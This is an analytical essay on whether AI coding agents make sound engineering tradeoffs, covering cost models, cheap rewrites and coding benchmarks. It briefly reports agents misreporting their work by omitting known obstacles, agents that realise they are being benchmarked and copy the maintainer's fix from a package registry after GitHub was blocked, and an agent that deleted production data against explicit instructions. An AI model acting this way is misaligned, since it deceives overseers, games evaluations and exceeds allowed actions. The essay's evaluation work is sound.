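Lu and colleagues give a small real example. They asked agents to send every warning in a C++ project through a new function, LOG_WARNING, which prints to standard error, the stream programs use for error messages. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, consistently sent the first line of a multi-line warning through the function and the other lines directly to the stream. This prints the same text as sending every line through the function, so no test of the program's current output could distinguish the two. But if somebody later changes the function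 to write to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will still appear on screen.

Even a lab willing to wait for the consequences would get a noisy signal. The payments firm's yearly failure rate is 10 per cent with the table and 2 per cent with the broker. To detect that difference at ordinary statistical confidence, the lab would need about 140 such firms running each design for a year.

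That calculation also weakens the objection. No engineer has watched 280 payment queues, so experienced engineers can't have learned this tradeoff mainly from the consequences of their own choices. They presumably learned much of it from colleagues, reviews and other people's accounts of disasters, and pretraining data includes a good deal of the same material. The objection rules out end-of-task rewards as the sole source of judgement, but it doesn't show that a model can't acquire that judgement. An engineer who has dealt with a failed queue may still weigh the risk differently from someone who has only read about it.

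Training can also take into account how a design affects later work. One way is to divide a task into checkpoints, each of which adds new requirements to software the agent has already written. If the reward is the total over all the checkpoints, it partly reflects how well the first design handles later requirements. A task might start with the welcome email, add a reminder three days after signup, then multiply the volume by a hundred or switch off the database machine. An agent that had put the queue behind one small module would find the later stages easier, and training would reinforce that choice.

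What the agent learns depends on which futures the task writers choose. If the product grows in nine tasks out of ten, the agent will learn to build for growth, and at the startup that habit wastes about 25 days. To teach yagni as well, the writers would have to end many tasks without the expected growth and put reliable clues in the opening request about whether growth was likely. Somebody would also have to estimate how often real products grow.

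Rubrics deal with the delay differently, because a maintainer who has worked on a codebase for a long time can predict a problem and write a criterion for it. In the LOG_WARNING task, a blocker criterion required agents to send the whole message through the function. An agent that failed to do this lost its entire score immediately, for a fault that might not cause trouble for years. This works only for problems that maintainers foresee. FrontierCode shows that maintainers can express their foresight as criteria. But Cognition built it to test models, so it doesn't show how much of that foresight a model trained on the criteria would apply to an unfamiliar project.

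Repository histories record the consequences of design decisions. A lab could take a decision from 2019, ask a model to make it again, and score the choice against the bug fixes and rewrites that followed. But a history covers only the design that the project chose. If a team replaced its job table after two years, the table may have been a mistake, or it may have been a cheap first version that kept the company in business until it needed something better. Successful products also attract more changes than failed ones, so a score that counted rewrites would partly penalize success. And a history seldom records the budget or the size of the team.

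### What the labs report about their own models

The labs' assessments mostly concern research engineering, the work of building and running AI experiments, which overlaps only partly with product design. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 41 real bugs from its own research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. The model scored 78.05 per cent, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which OpenAI says is below its indicative threshold for "High" capability at AI self-improvement. But a bug usually has a right answer, which may not be true of a design decision such as which queue to use. Astra also beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at speeding up the small training run, but OpenAI says the task doesn't demonstrate an ability to "design, derisk, and operate" a full-scale one.

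When earlier models filled their context windows, the harness replaced the session record with a summary, which could omit why a fix had failed. Astra can keep notes across context windows and search the earlier text, a feature that OpenAI introduced as experimental. The agent can therefore recover why it rejected a design earlier in the session, but not why the team rejected one years ago.

Some of the judgement that users see in agents comes from the harness. Astra scored 53.3 per cent on the main set of FrontierCode tasks when OpenAI ran it with a message similar to part of the one in Codex, its coding product. The message included an instruction to avoid "unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity". Many human teams put the same advice in their guidelines, so needing it is not a serious failing, but we can't tell from the score what the model would have done without it.

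Anthropic has asked its staff whether a model could replace a colleague. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the company's safety assessments, reports that a 16-person survey was the main basis for its verdict on the autonomy of Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 18 people took part. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that one of them thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of qualifying after three months of work on its harness. Anthropic suspected that clarification would lower these numbers. Even if the 18 were a random sample, the share of all staff who thought the model already qualified could plausibly be anything from under 1 per cent to 27 per cent. The question was also about a junior job as a whole, and junior engineers seldom make the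 largest design decisions.

In June, Anthropic still rated Claude Mythos 5 "well below the capability level of our human engineers" at automated AI research and development. It said external testing by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, was consistent with this. Anthropic has since released newer models, which neither assessment covers.

OpenAI's assessment changed within eleven weeks. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports from the model's system card that in November OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to have met the High threshold for self-improvement, which none of its previously released models had met. This supports the view that agents are improving quickly and that weaknesses seen in the spring may not last. It is indirect evidence about tradeoffs, though, because a model can become much better at running experiments without becoming better at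 choosing a queue for three people to maintain.

OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. This directly affects tradeoffs because a maintainer may depend on the report to learn, for instance, that the agent couldn't make the broker restart safely and used a database table instead. If the agent leaves this out, the payments firm takes on a risk that nobody with the authority to accept it knows about.

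## How cheap code changes the tradeoffs

The third position in this debate is that agents have made replacement code quick to write. A bad choice of job queue, for example, has always been hard to correct, partly because somebody had to write the replacement by hand. If a rewrite takes days instead of a year, many choices that engineers used to agonise over matter much less, and so does whether a person or an agent makes them.

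Engineers planned to throw code away long before agents could write it. According to Martin Fowler's *Sacrificial Architecture*, Google's rule was to design a system for ten times its current needs and to expect to rewrite it before those needs grew a hundredfold. But each rewrite took skilled people away from other work, so a firm had to be fairly sure it needed one.

### The argument for disposable code

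The best evidence that rewrites have become cheap comes from Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Its team had written 535,496 lines in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and kept having to fix the resulting crashes and leaks. Rust, another language, catches many of those mistakes before the program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), estimates that a rewrite by hand would have taken three engineers a year, with no fixes or new features in the meantime, and says the team would never have done it. In May 2026, Sumner supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time and merged the rewrite after 11 days. The model use would have cost an outside customer about $165,000.

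Sumner writes that until very recently, the choice of language was "a one-way decision" for such a project. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto went further in a comment that Willison quotes, saying that Bun could probably move to any language in a week or two, so Rust is expendable too. Anthropic owns Bun and sells the model, which gives it a reason to publicise the story. But the Rust version has been running inside Anthropic's coding product since June.

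A guide from Anthropic (2026) describes a smaller project in which Mike Krieger turned a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript. Krieger had agents do the whole migration three times, which hardly any firm would pay engineers to do. After each of the first two attempts, he used the result to improve the agents' instructions and threw the code away.

Chad Fowler (a different writer from Martin Fowler) has made the most careful case for working this way. In *Regenerative Software* (December 2025), he argued that teams should preserve interfaces, behaviour and evaluations, and treat the code itself as replaceable. In *Most of Your Architecture Was Just Expensive Code*, Fowler (2026) distinguishes two reasons why a decision can be hard to change: much of the system's meaning may depend on it, or the code may take a lot of work to rewrite. Agents mostly remove the second reason. To tell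 the two apart, he suggests imagining that an agent regenerated the system tomorrow and asking which differences you would care about. Few people would care about a new web framework, but they would care if the payments service could now edit the ledger directly.

Charity Majors, co-founder of the monitoring company Honeycomb, adopted a similar view within a year. In a June 2025 post, Majors wrote that no test suite could make new code as trustworthy as code that had run in production for two years. By spring 2026, Majors considered half of that post out of date, as explained in *What Handcrafted Servers Taught Us About Handcrafted Code*. Engineers used to repair servers by hand but now replace them from templates, and Majors expects the same change for code. However, Majors says that the tools for this don't exist yet and that nobody can regenerate something they haven't defined.

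Bun's team had defined its product unusually well. Its tests made over a million checks and were written in a language other than Zig or Rust, so the team could apply them equally to both versions. Anthropic's guide lists a rigorous check of this kind as a prerequisite. Many projects lack one, and a new product has no older version to copy.

In *Writing code is cheap now*, Willison makes the narrower, more plausible claim that cheap code disrupts engineers' intuitions about tradeoffs, such as whether a tidier function is worth an extra hour. But good code still costs significantly more than new code, because somebody has to confirm that it works and solves the right problem.

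### The job queue with cheap code

Suppose agents cut the work of building and migrating by 80 per cent and the rest of the earlier cost model stays the same. A cut of that size is plausible. If an engineer-day costs $1,000, the Bun rewrite cost about $176,000 in labour and model use, 77 per cent less than the $750,000 it would have cost by hand. The $176,000 excludes the fixes and reviews that followed.

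| | Build | Running | Outgrown | Failure | Total | Before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup, A (database) | 0.6 | 6 | 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 | 2 | 9.8 | 17 |
| Startup, B (broker) | 3 | 24 | 0.02 × 6 = 0.1 | 2 | 29.1 | 41.6 |
| Payments firm, A (database) | 0.6 | 6 | 0.9 × 24 = 21.6 | 50 | 78.2 | 167 |
| Payments firm, B (broker) | 5 | 24 | 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 | 10 | 40.2 | 65 |

Both companies should make the same choices as before, but the broker's lead at the payments firm falls from 102 days to 38, and that lead now depends on the failure term. Without that term, the broker would previously still have led by 62 days, because the firm would almost certainly outgrow the table. Now the table would lead by 2 days.

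The broker is now the better choice for the payments firm even if the firm never outgrows the table. Growth forecasts therefore no longer affect its decision, as was already true for the startup.

Cheap code therefore weakens the case for preparing early. In the earlier example of a startup with a 90 per cent chance of growth and a 120-day migration, the broker used to save about 76 days, but with cheap code it saves less than one. Yagni becomes good advice for many more teams, because a team that waits and turns out to be wrong can catch up quickly.

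Having agents write the code doesn't reduce the risk or the work of running the system. Together these made up a third of the days the payments firm could expect to spend or lose with the database table, and they now make up 72 per cent. Agents may eventually reduce the running work as well. If that also fell by 80 per cent, the startup would waste only about 5 days on a broker it didn't need, but the payments firm's expected losses would still be 50 days.

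Cheap code could make failures more likely. Chad Fowler points out that the effort of changing a large system used to protect it, because nobody casually spent six months changing who was allowed to do what. An agent can remove such a restriction in seconds. The payments firm loses 5 days for each percentage point added to its yearly failure rate, as long as the whole broker now takes to build.

### What stays expensive

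Agents save much less time on moving live data. New payments keep arriving while the payments firm moves from its table to a broker, so a job may end up in both queues and charge a customer twice, or end up in neither and never run. The firm can't throw away its customers' records the way Krieger could throw away two failed attempts. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly recounts how an agent from the company Replit deleted months of production data in seconds, despite explicit instructions to change nothing. If half of the original 120-day migration was data work that agents can't shorten, the migration takes 72 days instead of 24, and the broker's lead goes back up to 79 days.

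Interfaces that outsiders depend on are similar, because the owner can rewrite its own code but not the outsiders' code. The Bun rewrite passed every existing test and still introduced 19 known regressions. For example, Bun had always ignored a stray byte at the end of certain text files, but the Rust version crashed on it until the team restored the old behaviour. No test had covered this behaviour, so the only record of it was the old code. Summarising the essay *The Implementation Remembers*, Fowler makes the general point that mature systems contain lessons in their retries, timeouts and exceptions that nobody wrote down.

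A security failure can do harm that a later fix won't undo. In Chad Fowler's example, an agent fixes a timing bug in refunds by letting the payments code write directly to the ledger. The tests pass and the code is simpler, but an attacker who breaks into the payments service can now alter the accounts. An agent could restore the boundary between the two in minutes, but that wouldn't recover any stolen money. Fowler proposes an automatic check that rejects any change in which payments code accesses the ledger's storage. Such checks work well for rules about which parts of the code may use which others, but much less well for behaviour that depends on several systems at once. Bun's team put its code through 11 rounds of security review after the merge.

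Writing code faster doesn't speed up regulatory review. In the United States, the maker of an insulin pump generally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a version with software changes that could significantly affect safety. An agent might rewrite the dosing code overnight and draft the application, but the maker would still have to produce evidence that the new version is safe and wait for the FDA to review it.

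People also need time to understand a system. O'Reilly's article describes an engineer who was called to an outage and didn't know that the failing service used a database. A colleague had accepted an agent's change three months earlier, the tests had passed, and nobody had documented the new dependency. The Zig project refuses AI-written contributions partly for this reason. Willison quotes Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation, who explains that its maintainers review newcomers' work mainly to develop people they can trust later, and even a perfect change from an agent doesn't help them do that.

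### Who the code is for

If agents will maintain the code, perhaps engineers should stop judging it by how easily people can read it. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that produced about a million lines of code in five months without writing any by hand. The team accepts code that is correct, maintainable and legible to future agents, even if it doesn't suit human taste. For example, it had agents write their own version of a small public package so that they could inspect and test all of it. Many human reviewers would call that needless duplication. The team also merges changes with few checks, since "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible for a team that produces changes more slowly.

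In other respects, the team was stricter than most human teams. Early on, it fixed the application's layers and the dependencies allowed between them, which firms usually put off until they have hundreds of engineers. Agents also copied bad patterns already in the code, and engineers spent every Friday cleaning up until they automated the work. So cheap code made it more urgent to set an architecture early, which is an exception to the lesson of the job queue. The product was still internal, and Lopopolo doesn't know whether its design will stay coherent over several years.

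Code that is easier for people to understand also seems easier for agents to work with. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) had models restructure 5,000 short programs from coding competitions, each scored with CodeHealth, a measure of how easy code is for people to understand. The risk that a model would break a program was 15 to 30 per cent lower for programs with healthy scores. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) ran 465 agent-written pull requests through a set of reviewing and fixing agents. The agents processed 3.5 to 6.1 per cent less text for each extra point on CodeHealth's ten-point scale, or roughly 22 to 35 per cent less for a typical healthy change than for a typical unhealthy one.

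That association disappeared once the researchers adjusted for file size, so agents may mostly need smaller files. Both teams also include researchers from CodeScene, which sells the metric. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) measures maintainability by how well another agent can build on the code, instead of using a human standard.

The main reply is that people still have to diagnose failures that agents can't. Willison (2026) quotes Florian Herrengt's description of a team on its fourth attempt to fix a bug. The person responsible for the feature doesn't know where its data comes from and asks Claude. Claude answers confidently, but nobody on the team can tell whether the answer is true. Dex Horthy of HumanLayer tried to run software development without people reading the code. According to Chad Fowler, after several serious failures the team reportedly found it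 easier to rebuild parts by hand than to recover what the agents had made. Fowler agrees with Horthy that teams must keep reading code for now, but expects automatic checks to take over more of the work.

When a system fails, its engineers may have too little time to start learning how it works. In 2012, in a failure that involved no AI, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes after engineers reused an old switch without knowing that it still activated code abandoned nine years earlier. According to O'Reilly's article, their first attempt at a fix increased the losses because they removed the new code from the servers where it was working correctly.

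People don't have to understand every line, though. Chad Fowler notes that senior engineers never memorised large systems, and relied on knowing what each part was for, where its boundaries lay and what had to stay true. The startup can let agents write its welcome-email worker in any style, because replacing it takes less than a day. At the payments firm, engineers must be able to find out quickly why a payment ran twice, so the rules for retrying jobs and the records of what happened should be clear to people, even if much of the other code isn't.

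Agents already diagnose many failures themselves, as Astra did in OpenAI's test on research bugs. If they keep improving, the failures left for people will be fewer but harder. *Good vibes, bad vendors* warns that if an AI supplier disappears, a firm that has let its own expertise lapse may have nobody who can maintain its software.

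## Would the people who own the code accept the agent's change?

Maintainers often have good reasons to reject working code, so their merge decisions test an agent's choices better than a test suite does. Three groups have graded agents on these decisions or on imitations of them. In all three sets of results, agents produce working code much more often than code its owners would want, although the best scores rose quickly during 2026.

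### Reviewers who did not know the author

Only one of the studies, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), had human maintainers judge the changes directly. Four active maintainers of the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 pull requests by agents, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. The agents had attempted 95 real issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that counts an issue as solved if the change passes a set of tests. Of the 296 pull requests, 265 had passed. METR included the other 31 to see whether good work was failing the tests, and found that this had happened on only one of 27 issues.

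METR also slipped in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these. They rated the average human change as 90 per cent of the way to being mergeable, so most of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. Still, if maintainers turn down almost a third of the work that their own projects once accepted, a raw merge rate makes any author look worse than they are. METR therefore compares the agents with this baseline:

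adjusted gap = test pass rate − (merge rate / 0.68)

For example, if maintainers accept 34 per cent of a model's changes, its adjusted acceptance rate is 50 per cent. Averaged over five models, the test pass rate was 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rate and 34.9 points higher than the unadjusted one. These gaps imply that about 58 per cent of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23 per cent, or roughly a third after the adjustment.

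The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good work by agents as often as good work by people. It also relies on only 47 changes, and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty from that small sample. Given sampling error alone, the true baseline could be anywhere from 54 to 80 per cent, which would put the adjusted gap between about 15 and 29 points, so the gap is real but its exact size is uncertain.

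Maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Those are bugs that the tests missed, so they are little evidence about tradeoffs. Maintainers rejected other changes that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards, putting the future of the codebase ahead of a working fix. These complaints about quality became more prominent as models improved. Maintainers accepted barely more changes from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the newer model's failures were due only to bad code, while the older model's had failed the tests. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. However, the human solutions to the benchmark's tasks changed only about 17 lines on average, so few tasks can have involved a choice as large as whether to use a database table or a message broker.

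METR doesn't claim to have found a basic limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas people usually revise their work after a review, and METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the complaints about quality. But METR also made acceptance easier by deleting the agents' stray debugging files and asking reviewers to overlook missing tests. METR found some evidence that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when it counts only models that led the field when they came out.

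The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figures are for agents that few teams would choose today. METR also notes that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more code. The OpenAI team that accepts code based on how easily future agents can read it would probably have merged some of what these maintainers sent back.

### Tests that fit the agent's own design

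A benchmark can test larger design decisions only if its instructions leave some of them open, and that makes automatic grading difficult. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to the benchmark that METR used, and estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of its tasks are broken. Some have tests that require details missing from the instructions, so correct solutions fail, and others have tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes pass. Longer instructions can prevent the unfair failures, but they also leave the agent fewer design decisions. The instructions for one SWE-Bench Pro task run to almost 5,900 characters and specify the names of functions, what they return and which files they belong in.

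Snorkel AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, built *Senior SWE-Bench* with researchers at Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The benchmark consists of 100 underspecified tasks drawn from pull requests in 12 open-source projects, mostly by engineers who had made at least 100 earlier changes to the same project. Some tasks are bugs or performance problems to investigate, and others are features or migrations to design. One sample request is 549 characters long and reads like an office chat message. It describes a database backlog on the live system that keeps growing until someone restarts the service, and the agent has to find the cause and fix it.

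Nobody can write the tests for such a task entirely in advance, because each agent may build something with a different interface. Snorkel AI therefore has a second agent write tests to fit each solution.

1. An expert writes a recipe for testing each required behaviour, without fixing the interface.
2. The coding agent under test receives the request and submits its change.
3. The testing agent reads the change and the recipe, and writes scripts that exercise the behaviour through whatever interface the change provides.
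4. A model reviews the scripts and may ask for revisions. It can also discard the attempt if the scripts are invalid or seem designed to help the change pass.
5. The scripts run like ordinary tests, with no model involved.

Before using a task, Snorkel runs this process three times on the expert's solution, which must pass every time, and three times on an empty change, which must always fail. It discards less than 5 per cent of attempts. Coding agents made many kinds of mistakes when writing the tests from a single prompt, though Snorkel's researchers had first assumed a strong agent could do it.

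Snorkel limits the tests to what it considers fair: behaviour that the request describes, conventions that affect how the program works, and general good practice to which there is "no defensible alternative". An agent can fail for writing an interface that might return 20 million items at once, but not for giving a directory an unexpected name. The rule is sensible, but it prevents the tests from judging engineering tradeoffs, which are choices between defensible alternatives. If the welcome email were one of these tasks, the tests could fail a queue that lost emails, but they would have to accept either the database table or the broker.

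Any preference between the two would have to come from the four quality gates. A change must satisfy a rubric for the task, avoid bloat, follow the codebase's practices and compare tolerably with the expert's solution. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, grade the code on qualities such as minimality, approach and craftsmanship, and Snorkel averages their scores. A score above 2 out of 5 passes, which Snorkel likens to scoring above a D at school. Passing therefore means that the code isn't materially poor, but not that a senior engineer would have designed it the same way.

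In October 2026, four models tied for first in Snorkel AI's results, at 34.7 per cent, when changes had to both work and clear the quality gates. On behaviour alone, they scored 53.7 to 62.1 per cent. By late November, two newer models had overtaken them. The last column below shows the share of each model's working changes that also cleared the quality gates.

| Model | Behaviour alone | With quality gates | Share of working changes that clear them |
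|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9% | 34.7% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4% | 27.7% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |

So even the leading models write a lot of working code that fails a low standard of quality. The totals look harsher, though, because a change must pass every gate. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of six independent gates, two for behaviour and four for quality, would pass all six only 53 per cent of the time. The table also shows signs of progress, as Opus 5.5 has more than twice the overall score of Opus 4.7. Most of that gain comes from quality, because its score on behaviour alone is only about a third higher.

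The ranking at the top deserves less attention, because Opus 5.5 leads the four tied models by about four tasks. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) examined an earlier tie between Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had solved 33 of the 95 tasks that counted. Together they had solved 55 different tasks, but only 13 were solved by all three. The overlap would have been about four tasks if their successes had been unrelated, and all 33 if difficulty alone had decided the outcome. Different tasks therefore seem to be hard for different models, or the models are rather erratic. A firm could run all three and get an acceptable change for more than half of the tasks, but someone would have to identify which change was acceptable.

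### Adding steps to Harbor

One of the tasks comes from Harbor, a program for running tests of AI agents. A Harbor test used to have one instruction at the beginning and one check at the end. The engineer who made the original change wanted a test to have several steps, each with its own instruction and check.

According to the engineer's account in Snorkel's talk, there were countless ways to do this. Harbor could have run each step in isolation, or let users link steps into a branching graph. The engineer and Harbor's maintainer settled on a configuration that lists the steps, where to find them and where to save their results. They chose it because it was simple and every existing test would keep working. The tradeoff was that a list can't express some arrangements that a graph would have allowed.

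The engineer then made some smaller decisions. Each step produces a score, and users might want the average or only the last one, so the engineer provided both. A step that lacks a score the others have counts as a complete failure and gets zero. Each step can also prepare its own environment, and the engineer hadn't considered that this preparation could fail unnoticed. During review, Harbor's maintainer pointed out that every step needed a health check, as existing tests already had, because otherwise someone could end up debugging a very expensive run.

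Snorkel gives the agent general background, a few design notes and a description of what users should be able to do. The engineer's version recognises a multi-step test by its "steps" directory, but an agent may use another name, such as "phases". An ordinary, prewritten test checks that old single-step tests still run. For the new behaviour, a testing agent follows an expert's instructions to check that the steps run in order and that Harbor combines their results correctly. It adapts these checks to the solution's names and layout. The judges then compare the code with the engineer's.

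No attempt by a leading model has cleared every gate on this task, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds. Snorkel's success rates for most tasks are multiples of one-ninth, so each probably rests on nine attempts, and an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all nine about one time in thirteen. The rates for individual tasks also didn't change when Opus 5.5 and Astra were added to the leaderboard, so they may cover only older models. Nor does a success rate of zero distinguish agents that chose a worse overall design from agents that chose the same one but forgot the health check.

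The health check also makes the comparison somewhat unfair, because the expert's solution includes what a maintainer had pointed out, while the agent works alone and submits once. The human author would have missed the same thing without a review. A fair test of an agent as a colleague would evaluate the version it submits after receiving the maintainer's comments.

In July, no agent solved about half of the benchmark's tasks, but on most of those at least one agent passed the behaviour tests. Very few of the tasks seem impossible, because agents solved all but about five of them when Snorkel gave extra hints.

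### FrontierCode's scores and pass rates

Cognition's FrontierCode reflects the owners' opinions more closely, because maintainers of the projects wrote the rubrics that its graders apply. One criterion requires the agent's own tests to fail on the old, broken code, since a test that passes both before and after a fix doesn't verify the fix. Others limit how many lines a change may add. When a valid solution uses different names from the maintainer's, a model edits the tests or the code to match before the tests are run.

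At the launch in June 2026, Lu and colleagues reported that the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4 per cent on the 50 hardest tasks, followed by GPT-5.5 with 6.3 per cent. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3 per cent on the 100 hardest tasks and 51.8 per cent on all 150. Because the sets are nested, these results imply that it scored about 55 per cent on the middle 50 tasks and 87 per cent on the easiest 50. The much-quoted 13.4 per cent is therefore low partly because it covers only the hardest tasks. The model had severe trouble with those tasks, but the score does not show that maintainers would reject six out of seven of its changes in general.

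Nor is a score the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. That share is the pass rate, which counts every change that clears all the blockers. A passing change can still lose marks for qualities such as style and readability, so that:

score = pass rate × average mark of the changes that pass

Claude Sonnet 5 scored 53.8 per cent on the full set of tasks, with a pass rate of 57.6 per cent, according to Cognition. If both figures come from the same runs, the passing changes earned about 93 per cent of the available marks, and nearly all the marks the model lost overall were due to blockers rather than faults that a maintainer would accept. But the blockers include correctness, so these figures don't show how much of the loss came from bad design rather than bugs.

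The *FrontierCode 1.1* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, reports the scores on the 100 hardest tasks but not the pass rates. Epoch AI takes its data from Cognition, so its chart doesn't independently confirm Cognition's results. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives the latest scores for version 1.1, along with results for a harder version released in October.

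| Model | Score, version 1.1 | Score, version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The best score on the 100 hardest tasks rose by about 20 points between June and October, so a result from June is already a poor guide to what agents can do. The benchmark was also revised, which may explain part of the rise.

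Version 2.0 uses larger tasks. On average, its reference solutions change 67 per cent more files and 89 per cent more lines than those in version 1.1, and its tasks have 43 per cent more blocking criteria. The two leading models scored about 10 points lower on version 2.0 than on version 1.1, while the others in the table scored 19 to 27 points lower. The models looked fairly close on version 1.1, but the gap seems to widen when the work is larger and the request leaves more unspecified.

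Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, which covers requirements that an agent could work out from the request and the code. Suppose somebody reports that the startup's welcome email goes out twice whenever the worker restarts. If the reminder email has the same fault, a thorough agent fixes both. This tests whether the agent notices something nobody mentioned, which is part of good judgement, but not how it weighs one aim against another, because fixing both emails is simply right.

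Cognition concludes more broadly from its experience with its own agent, Devin, that models still struggle to respect unstated constraints and to "anticipate long-term consequences of their changes". The scores are better evidence for the first claim than for the second, because graders mark the change as soon as the agent has finished, before long-term consequences can appear.

### How far to trust a model that grades code

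METR paid people to read every change, but Snorkel and Cognition grade far too many changes for that, so they use models to judge qualities such as readability. Snorkel's evidence that its model judges are reliable is encouraging but limited. Its researchers first compared a single judge with expert human annotators. Ehrenberg reports that when they switched to two judges in July, agreement with people stayed about the same and scores became more consistent when the judges graded the same change again. Average scores also fell by about 4 per cent.

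A model might favour code written by itself or by related models, and both judges come from the companies whose models lead the table. Using one judge from each company does not protect a third company's models from this bias. Gemini 4 Argon passes the behaviour tests more often than Opus 4.8, by 56.4 per cent to 44.2, but falls behind it once the quality gates apply. That could reflect untidy code or the judges' preferences. Simple self-preference looks unlikely, though, because GPT-5.4 is one of the judges and only 41 per cent of its own working changes pass the quality gates, one of the lowest shares in the table.

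GPT-5.4 also solves only 16.8 per cent of the benchmark's tasks to the full standard. A weak engineer can still recognise poor work by comparing it with an expert's answer. But this kind of judge is least reliable when an agent submits something unusual and better than the expert's answer, and such cases should become more common as agents improve.

Human judgments are somewhat inconsistent too. In METR's study, maintainers turned down 15 of the 47 human changes that their projects had merged. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had five experienced engineers review each suspect task. They judged 249 of the benchmark's 731 tasks to be broken, while an automated review with a researcher's final decision found 200. The two reviews overlapped on the kind of fault in 74 per cent of cases. If competent people disagree this much, no model can match all of them, and a difference of a few points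 between two agents may depend on who decided which answers were correct.

The scoring method also affects the results. Snorkel's leaderboard had Fable 5 at 29.1 per cent in mid-July and 34.7 per cent two weeks later, although the model hadn't changed and the new judges were stricter. In between, Snorkel had run each model three times and restored seven tasks that it had previously left out because a leading model had cheated on them.

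Cheating is a particular problem for tests of judgement because an agent that copies the maintainer's fix hands in the maintainer's design as its own. Some agents noticed that they were probably in a benchmark and looked for the answer. Even when the code-hosting site GitHub was blocked, they could install a newer release of the same software from a public package registry, unpack it and copy the fix. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards* still exclude five tasks because of such cheating, and Cognition gives zero to any run that made unfair use of the internet.

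Both companies compare an agent's work with a reference solution to some extent, but they choose the reference differently. Snorkel uses the code of an engineer who knew the project well. In 80 per cent of the tasks in Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, the reference differs from what the project originally merged, because Cognition's audits often found faults in the merged code, including a security hole that its researchers reported to the maintainers. Cognition is therefore holding agents to a higher standard than the projects applied at the time. That is reasonable for a test of good engineering, but a busy maintainer might have accepted a change that fails the test.

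Snorkel and Cognition both have a commercial interest in their benchmarks. Snorkel benefits from a hard benchmark because it advertises the need for the expert-made data Snorkel sells, and Cognition competes with several of the companies whose models it ranks. Outsiders can check the half of Snorkel's tasks that it has published. Cognition keeps its tasks private so that models can't learn the answers, which means readers have to trust its description of them. Both companies rank Opus 5.5 first and GPT-6 Astra second despite using different tasks and graders, which is somewhat reassuring.

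### Choices that lie outside the review

Whether maintainers would accept a change does reflect some of the context of the decision. Harbor's maintainer wanted old tests to keep working because people were already using them, and an agent could infer that from the repository. It could also find a project's conventions, its existing libraries and the boundaries between its parts there. An agent that respects all of these has learned a good deal about the people who will maintain the code.

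But the requests that Snorkel and Cognition have published mostly leave out money, staffing and business risk. They describe what the software should do, but not how many engineers will maintain it or how much an hour-long failure would cost. If most projects in a benchmark resembled the startup, an agent that always built a database table would score highly without considering each project's circumstances.

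Open-source projects may also have unusual priorities. Many depend on volunteers, who can refuse a change because they don't want to maintain it, while a company may merge ugly code to keep a customer. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tests on private code licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and migrating customers. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 running in Anthropic's own harness, resolved 38.8 per cent. That is close to the leading results on open-source code, but it comes from 80 attempts at just ten tasks. Resolving a task also doesn't show that the work was the best use of the company's money.

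In nearly every task in these studies, somebody has already decided to make the change. An experienced engineer might advise that the feature isn't worth its upkeep, or that the team should wait six months to see whether customers ask for it. That advice may save more than any choice of queue could, but an agent that gave it would score zero on all of these benchmarks.

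## Do agents' designs hold up when requirements change?
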